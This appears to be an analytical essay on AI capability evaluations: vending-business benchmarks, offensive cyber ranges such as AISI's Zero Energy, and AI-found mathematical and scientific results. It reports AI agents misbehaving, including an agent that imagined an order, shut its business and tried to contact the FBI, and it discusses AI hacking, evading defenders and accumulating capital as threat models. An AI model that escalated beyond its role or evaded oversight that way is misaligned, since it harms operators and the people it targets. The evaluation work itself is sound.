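### Running a shop

Running a business differs from a freelance project because earlier decisions limit later ones. Money spent on the wrong stock, for example, isn't available for anything else. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, tests agents on this kind of work with a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and direct a second agent that stocks the machine and collects the cash. A formula determines daily sales from prices, product variety, day of the week, season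 and weather.

The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs in early 2025, and one person with no previous knowledge of the task had one five-hour run.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human | $844 | $844 |

The human baseline is very weak because it comes from one person, and net worth overstates the performance of an agent that buys too much inventory. Only one of the ten runs by the two models finished with more than the original $500 in cash.

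The models' worst runs are more informative. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Such breakdowns weren't clearly linked to when a model's memory filled up, so more memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them. A good average profit might make an occasional collapse tolerable to an owner with a hundred machines, but not to one who had put everything into a single machine.

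Andon Labs has since extended the simulation to a full year in Vending-Bench 2, and added an Arena in which several agents compete, each with one machine. Competition makes the test more realistic, since customers in the original simulation had no other machine to buy from. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a vending test across multiple sites, points out that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded or failed. Some newer business tests therefore trace profits and losses to particular actions.

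In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet called Claudius ran a small, real kiosk in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but according to The Decoder it lost money, became confused about its identity and was talked into selling tungsten cubes to employees for a small fraction of their value.

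In the second phase, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 ran the business with better software, including a system for tracking customers, and opened machines in New York and London. The shop became profitable, but it still had legal problems and customers still manipulated it. Anthropic wrote that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide.

Project Vend had customers who tried to cheat, an important feature that the simulation lacked. Anthropic's employees may have enjoyed this more than most shoppers would, but an agent with a lot of money would attract people with much stronger motives. The models in both phases are now old, so the results are only weak evidence about what Fable 5.2 could do. The second phase also changed the model, the software and the number of shops at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a better model.

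### How much delay could an AI-run firm avoid?

Even very capable AI may take a long time to change the economy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change. If AI finds promising drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless people change how they test medicines. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, airplanes and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy, because rules, habits and procedures had to change too.

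Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with results that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in just over a year, although nobody has a reliable automatic test for a good logo or floor plan. AI is evidently improving even at work that people have to judge by eye. But a client had already decided what each project should produce, while the founder of a company has to decide that without a brief. Freelance projects therefore fall between the two kinds of task, and rapid progress on them doesn't show that AI is catching up on the most open-ended work.

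One could reply to the argument about organizations that much of the delay comes from changing existing companies. A new firm run by AI would have no staff to retrain, no old software to replace and no managers worried about their jobs. Once one such firm worked, its owner could copy it. Kapoor and colleagues say many AI chief executives hold a stronger view, that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks.

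The weaker version is plausible, but only for delays inside the firm. An AI-run firm would still need customers to trust it, suppliers to deliver on time and somebody to take legal responsibility. A clinical trial would take as long for an AI-run company as for any other. The time a firm could save therefore depends on its business. The Kalshi trading system is close to the best case because it could trade without waiting for any company to adopt it. Even so, similar systems were soon competing for its profits.

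Competition would also reduce the hypothetical freelance agent's profits. If many agents had its costs and its 30% success rate, they would undercut one another until the price fell to $65/0.3, or about $217. Clients would pay much less and the economy would produce more, but the agents would have no profit left to spend. Mazeika and colleagues measure part of this effect as "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing all the index's projects. To stay profitable, an agent has to be better or cheaper than other AI agents, not just human freelancers.

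### The distance to a superpower

An agent with a superpower in economic productivity would outproduce everyone else combined. In a world economy of more than $100 trillion a year, it would have to produce well over $50 trillion. If it did freelance projects that paid $600 each and succeeded at 30% of them, it would have to attempt about 280 billion a year to earn $50 trillion, or more than 30 for every person alive. There is far less demand than that for freelance work, even before the price falls.

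The agent would have to expand into farming, manufacturing, construction and care, which these tests hardly cover. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but adds that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

An agent could become dangerous with far less than half the world's output. Backlund and Petersson chose a business test partly because many hypothetical AI disasters require the AI to acquire capital. An agent can support itself if it covers its costs, including the cost of checking its work, and controls an account that receives the money. If it reinvested a small profit, it could rent more computers and take on more work, as long as it could find customers and stay ahead of competitors.

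## Breaking into simulated company networks

An agent that can't earn enough money could try to steal it by hacking. Researchers can test this ability fairly realistically because they can build a whole computer network for an AI to attack without harming anybody.

### From puzzles to real software

The simplest hacking test is an isolated puzzle called a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find text hidden on a vulnerable computer. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles are easy to grade because software only has to check the text. But players publish solutions to public puzzles online, where a model may have read them. The puzzles also rarely include false leads, tedious exploration or monitoring that could catch an intruder.

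AISI, the UK government body behind the persuasion experiments, has a set of 95 narrow hacking tasks in four tiers of difficulty. No model could complete the expert tier before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took about 10 minutes to solve one puzzle that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours.

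Tests with known flaws add the complexity of real software. The model has to write a working attack on an old version of a program, using a flaw that the program's maker has since fixed. One such test, ExploitBench, uses 20 serious flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, according to the security company MindFort. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version of the test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training.

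Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out longer attacks. The model has to explore many linked computers, use what it learns on one to reach another, and recover when something fails.

The most open-ended tests use current, real software without planted flaws, so nobody knows in advance whether there is a way in. A model may need to find a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In simpler tests, the designers know that a solution exists, and the model can usually assume so too.

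AI agents quickly reach near-maximum scores on simpler tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the co-founder of a security firm whose AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The designers planted a route for the attacker to find. The model also started inside the network.

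In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps.

In a long attack, small differences in reliability matter a great deal. If a model completes each step with probability *q* and can't recover from a failure, it will complete all 32 steps with probability

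*q*³²

An overall success rate of 30% corresponds to a per-step success rate (*q*) of about 96.3%, and an overall rate of 60% corresponds to a *q* of about 98.4%. A model can therefore double its overall success rate by becoming only slightly more reliable at each step.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder, but the improvement could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.37). The later version was also the first model to complete AISI's Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary IT systems, so the test didn't show whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

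AISI gave each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. But the network had no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

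AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", based on how long human experts would need for the tasks that the model can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies almost a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the earlier projections.

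### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted attack route.

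AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of its median time and cost. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months that AISI spent designing, building and securing the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one, rather than AI attackers with human attackers.

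GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of reliability. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate under these conditions is 74% to 100%. Seven months earlier, the best model had finished an easier range in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence, since AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

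How the Astra models got in may matter more than how fast. AISI describes them as doing "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen any model do in its ranges before.

The test conditions limit what we can infer about attacks on real companies.

AISI tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure capability, but ordinary users would face those safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

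**Starting point.** A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. The chance of a successful attack from outside is

P(foothold) × P(success, given a foothold)

and the test measured only the second factor. This makes Zero Energy less impressive as a break-in, although The Last Ones also gave the model access from the start, so the comparison between the two ranges is still fair. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately.

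The most serious limitation is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and defenders have a 2% chance of catching and stopping the intruder at each one. An attacker that never makes a technical mistake would finish 52% of the time (0.98³²). If the chance per step were 10%, it would finish only 3% of the time. A model that solves every undefended run could fall anywhere in this range against defenders, depending on how well it hides.

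The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. They had no internet access, which probably made their task harder. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the range can measure. That is reasonable for similar undefended networks, but the same models could do much worse against a live security team.

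### Real systems and hidden intruders

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that have a clear objective but no planted flaw or prepared route. Some require finding a new flaw, and others require exploiting a known one in a realistic setting. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

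Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, which consists of ten long attack scenarios, and a set of 22 shorter "atomic" challenges.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
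| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, so people's predictions evidently aren't a very good guide to what is difficult for an AI. The elite challenges seem to be a real barrier, though, since neither model solved any.

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days of varying importance. One would let an attacker with network access to a widely used open-source database run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat. A third let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the relevant organizations.

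Irregular concluded that the model could be a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Yet the same model solved Zero Energy, which Constantin describes as hardened, in every completed run. These findings seem to conflict, but they concern different kinds of target. A company network contains many programs and settings, and an attacker may need only one weak combination of them, which a single well-protected product may not have.

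In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection. If this is also true elsewhere, the model's perfect record on Zero Energy considerably overstates how well it would do against a company that was watching for intruders. But a 52% score on short challenges can't be converted directly into a chance of staying hidden on a real network.

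### What real attackers are doing

Reports of real attacks cover some of what the simulations leave out, including defenders who respond. In late November 2026, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining software built for authorized security testing with either cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

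The NCSC found that AI-assisted attackers worked faster, searched more thoroughly and spent less than unassisted ones. But it said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect because they were noisy, although future tools might be stealthier. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency similarly expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing attackers' goals.

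A week later, the NCSC responded to Zero Energy with a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). There are at least four possible reasons why the models do original research in the laboratory while real attackers use AI to exploit old weaknesses:

- Most attackers don't have the best models. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at hacking. If that gap had persisted, open models would match Mythos Preview's April results between October 2026 and February 2027. The AI Security Institute later found a narrower gap, but warned that this might not predict how soon open models would match the most recent jumps.
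- Safeguards may stop some of the people who do have access to the best models.
- Old weaknesses are often enough. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that when AI models reached real systems by accident during tests in summer 2026, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.
- The NCSC can describe only the attacks that somebody has noticed. An attacker using a new flaw quietly would be much less likely to appear in its figures.

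For the last reason, field evidence can't rule out more advanced attacks. But it is good evidence that AI has made ordinary attacks cheaper, which may do a lot of harm even without new techniques. If every attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker could try 1,000 networks for $168,000. Even with a 1% success rate, they would get into about ten.

### When both sides have the same models

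Defenders can use AI to find and fix the same flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using leading models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform, and found and fixed several.

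Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. A simple model shows how attackers can gain even if both sides become equally faster at finding flaws. Suppose defenders find a given flaw at an average rate of *a* per day, attackers find it at a rate of *b*, and installing a fix takes *T* days after defenders find the flaw. If discoveries happen at random, the chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix is in place is

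1 − [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] × e^(−*bT*)

The fraction is the chance that defenders find the flaw first, and the last term is the chance that attackers then fail to find it while defenders install the fix. The figures below are invented.

| Average time to find the flaw, for each side | Time to install the fix | Chance attackers find it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 10 days | 55% |
| 10 days | 10 days | 82% |
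| 10 days | 1 day | 55% |

If attackers and defenders both find flaws ten times faster, the attackers benefit unless defenders also install fixes ten times faster. Installing a fix may require testing it, getting approval and interrupting a service that people need. These delays resemble the organizational ones that Kapoor and colleagues think will slow AI's effects on the economy.

Early access can reverse the result. If defenders get the faster model 30 days before attackers, and fixes take 10 days to install, defenders will have found and fixed 86% of such flaws before the attackers start. OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions than the public one. Software makers can also search their code before release, when no outsider can attack it yet. But some flaws are harder to find than others, and the ones left over would tend to be the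 hardest to find, where a more capable attacker has the biggest advantage.

### What a hacking superpower would require

By the civilization-wide standard, a system has a hacking superpower only if it can outperform everyone else combined, including defenders with their own AI. The system most likely to meet this standard is therefore an unreleased one far ahead of the next best. Tests should compare it with opponents who have the best models available to everyone else.

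AISI could start by adding defenders to a range like Zero Energy. They would spend months searching the network for vulnerabilities with the best available models and fixing what they found. A professional security team, also using AI, would then watch for an attack it knew was coming, and could disconnect machines or replace stolen passwords. If an agent repeatedly completed the attack from outside the network without being detected, that would be much stronger evidence than any result so far, though it would only show that the agent could beat one team.

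A second test could compare the system with the whole world's security researchers. Testers would choose a large collection of widely used software, and count the serious flaws that the system found in a year and those that everyone else found. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the system finds 300 and everyone else finds 200, including 120 of the same ones. The system has then found 60% of the flaws that others discovered independently. If all flaws were equally easy to find, this would suggest that it finds about 60% of all flaws, and that the total is

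300 × 200 / 120 = 500

The others would have found only 40% of the estimated total. The true total is probably higher because flaws vary in difficulty, but the comparison between the system's 300 flaws and the others' 200 doesn't depend on that estimate. Testers should also record how long the 180 flaws that only the system found stay unknown to everyone else. If others find most of them within weeks, an attacker would have to use them quickly.

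To have a hacking superpower, a system would have to keep control of many well-defended networks while software makers, governments and other AI systems tried to remove it. Even a large secret stock of software flaws wouldn't be enough if the system could attack only a few organizations before defenders noticed, shared what they learned and fixed the same flaws everywhere. Researchers can't safely test this on the real internet, but they could connect many simulated companies, let their defenders share information, and measure how much the attacker still controlled after several weeks.

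## New results in mathematics and science

An open problem in mathematics is one that everyone who tried has failed to solve, so an AI that solves one has done something no human had managed. Showing this doesn't require recruiting experts or designing a fair contest, as it does for persuasion, strategy or hacking.

A proof is also much easier to check than to find. A mathematician who would never have thought of a proof can often follow it line by line, and software can do this more reliably. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intend, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. The judges can therefore be much less capable than the system that produced the proof, which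 isn't the case when they judge a political strategy or a business plan.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on since 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of rules. Here is a tiny example:

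(*x* or *y* or *z*) and (not *x* or not *y* or *z*) and (not *x* or *y* or not *z*)

At least one item in every bracket has to be true. Making *x* true and the other two variables false solves the puzzle, which anyone can check in seconds. Three variables have 2³ = 8 possible settings, and each bracket rules out exactly one, so this puzzle has five solutions. With 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰ settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

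Good methods don't try every setting. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page that tracks the record, the best method in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps for *n* variables, or 2^(0.386*n*). For 100 variables, that is roughly 400 billion steps instead of 10³⁰. Under ETH, there is some constant *c* greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles. Researchers might therefore lower the 0.386, but not below *c*.

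The evidence for the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was mostly that people had failed to find much faster algorithms. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, told his students that after more than 50 years of effort the best methods barely improved on brute force. Theorists later showed that if ETH was true, many other problems must be hard too. Those problems may still be hard, but ETH no longer supports that conclusion.

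Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes OpenAI's method. The number of steps is 2 raised to a power that grows in proportion to

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any positive *c*. This refutes ETH. The method also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

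*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the paper's method on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. The model wrote 14 million tokens without human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Both companies have Lean proofs. OpenAI's proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis. Lean can't check whether the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, but Szeider checked this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and confirmed that it does.

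People contributed more after the discovery. 许 (2026) reported in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and check its proof. He recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI didn't pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release. Other theorists posted simpler proofs within days.

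A correct proof that hardly anyone understands is still good evidence of ability, but it is less useful to science. Fortnow (2026), in *Reading Messy Proofs*, recalls that as a graduate student he checked every step of an important proof but could not explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data".

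### How far beyond human mathematicians?

The simpler proofs show that people could understand the argument quickly once they knew it existed. People might have found it themselves if more of them had tried, but most theorists believed ETH, and few people spend years trying to disprove something they think is true. An AI can try anyway, because a failed attempt uses some computing time but doesn't set back a career. This is a real advantage, but it comes partly from persistence and having little to lose, and we can't tell from one result how much comes from deeper insight.

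ETH was one of many successes. In May 2026, after OpenAI's model solved a famous problem about distances between points, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggested that such results might be rare. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) admits that this "did not age well". OpenAI solved ten more problems in August. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize.

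On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems given to it, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700, none of which people had solved.

One of the October manuscripts gives a faster way to multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ operations to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, and decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI's method lowered it to 2.25. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a proof in November that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. The proof is arguably more impressive than the faster method, because it applies to every possible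 method, including those nobody has thought of.

Fortnow judged that the October release amounted to more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades combined. This comparison of one company's output with a whole profession's is unusually close to Bostrom's test for a superpower. But Bostrom's test compares an agent with the rest of civilization, which here includes Anthropic, whose model refuted ETH by itself. Theoretical computer science is also a small part of technology research, and it suits AI unusually well because the work can be done entirely on a computer.

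P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, remains open. Fortnow (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026) thinks settling it will require new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, though he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

### Physics problems with known answers

Much of science has no equivalent of Lean. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert would typically need about a day or less for each without AI. Every problem has a numerical answer that is hard to guess, and software compares the AI's answer with the specialist's.

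GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the best open-weight model got 27. Astra still got 46 without web search, which suggests that it had memorized much of the research literature. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once. If the problems are a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate is 89% to almost 100%.

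One problem is to calculate a property of a black hole in four dimensions, and a published paper contains the corresponding calculation in five. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. One of the paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that an expert would probably notice.

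The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the specialists had made subtle errors. The specialists' first attempts at their own problems were therefore less accurate than Astra's. This is strong evidence of superhuman calculation, but it also shows that a test is weaker when the answer key comes from people who are no better than the system being tested. Reviewers look again when the AI disagrees with the key, but they are unlikely to notice an error that both have made. Even when the key is right, numerical agreement with it doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid, as *PHYRD* (2026), which introduces another physics test, warns.

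Chandra and colleagues chose "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to a slightly new case. They point out that a calculation comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, found a good question and turned it into something solvable. In their experience, AI agents propose dull questions and are bad at switching to an easier problem when the original is too hard. They did not measure this, and they acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

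The mathematical results also don't show whether AI can choose good problems, since people had posed ETH 27 years before AI refuted it. To test this, testers could mix new research questions from AI systems and physicists, then see which ones specialists choose to work on without knowing who proposed them.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, a total of up to 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20.

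One candidate for a new result is the discovery of a group of molecules built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Repeated DNA sequences near the enzyme's gene resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent noticed the repeats "by eye". Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the agent made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

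Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this account. In Hunt (2026), *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he called Claude's discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

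The possible explanations imply very different abilities. If Claude found the system independently, arriving second doesn't affect how we assess its skill, and the match with a specialist team's work is reassuring. If information leaked from the Copenhagen team, the episode may show little more than good recall. If Anthropic's scientists steered the search, people supplied some of the judgment behind the agents' work. "High-level direction" could mean "find something interesting" or "look for repeats near reverse transcriptases", and the second instruction would have narrowed the search considerably.

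Mathematics has this problem too, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it was produced without help. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) expects researchers to word their disclosures about AI carefully, or even misleadingly, once universities use them in hiring. An academic may want to play down the AI's role, while an AI company has an incentive to play it up. For ETH, it helps that two companies reached the same result separately.

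For the enzyme system, Anthropic could publish every instruction and a full record of the search. A better test would use discoveries that several laboratories have made but kept away from every AI system. Testers could give agents the same databases with different amounts of guidance, and see how much help the agents needed to make the same discoveries.

In early October, the function of the enzyme system was still unknown. The search took less than a day, but finding out what an unfamiliar enzyme does requires growing cells, making proteins and waiting for results.

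### From a proof to a working machine

The refutation of ETH is almost useless for building the weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft that Bostrom had in mind. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method is just exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store a puzzle big enough for the method to help. Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will beat the techniques in today's practical 3-SAT software.

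Some discoveries work as soon as somebody writes them down, such as a new way to break a code. Most technologies have to go through repeated rounds of designing, building and testing. If *k* is the number of rounds, the total time is

*k* × (design time + building time + testing time)

Better judgment can save much more time than faster thinking. Suppose a new engine needs 20 rounds of development, each with 2 weeks of design, 6 of building and 4 of testing, for a total of 240 weeks. An AI that designs instantly would cut this only to 200 weeks. An AI that designs no faster than people but learns twice as much from each test would need 10 rounds, or 120 weeks.

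Accurate simulation can save even more time. If design is instant and simulation replaces 15 of the 20 rounds in almost no time, the engine will take 50 weeks. In one of Chandra and colleagues' problems, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and an AI can compute the flow from known equations without a wind tunnel. Such methods should help most with aircraft, engines and computer chips, whose physics people understand well. AI research is also convenient because its experiments run on computers. Simulation helps less in biology, where researchers often don't know the relevant rules well enough to program them. An AI could run many biological experiments in parallel, but this doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last.

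Manufacturing adds more delay. A laboratory can make one good battery by hand, but making a million requires machines, materials, workers and a process that produces few faulty batteries. Building a factory can take years. An AI might design a better factory, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and suppliers to deliver.

General-purpose language models can now control robots, though not very reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A job requiring five such tasks in a row would succeed about 8% of the time (0.61⁵) if the robot couldn't recover from mistakes. The simulation may also leave out wear, spills and broken equipment. But an AI could use other kinds of machines, as factories mostly do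 with machines built for one job, and could pay commercial laboratories and workshops to do what it can't. It would then have to work at their pace, and they might refuse to build a weapon if they recognized it.

A convincing test of technology research would follow one harmless product, such as a battery, from the first idea to the factory. The AI would receive a fixed budget and targets for energy, lifetime and cost. Before each experiment it would predict the result, so testers could see whether it understood the chemistry or was only trying many recipes. An independent laboratory would build the battery from the AI's written instructions and record every correction its technicians had to make. For comparison, a good industrial team would work towards the same targets with the same budget and publicly available AI tools.

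The number of batteries each side had to build before reaching the target would show how far the AI's judgment could replace experiments. A factory would then make several thousand batteries from the winning design, and testers would measure how many met the target and what each one cost. To learn about weapons, testers could give the AI's designers a harmless moving object to track and let a rival team change how it moves after every round.

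## AI that speeds up AI research

An AI that is good at AI research produces a better researcher, rather than a better product such as a battery. Bostrom calls this skill intelligence amplification and gives it special weight because a system strong in it could acquire the other five capabilities. It might start with no talent for hacking or persuasion and design a successor that has both. A system that excelled only at persuasion would have to persuade AI researchers to do that work.

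Bostrom sums up the pace of progress in a formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

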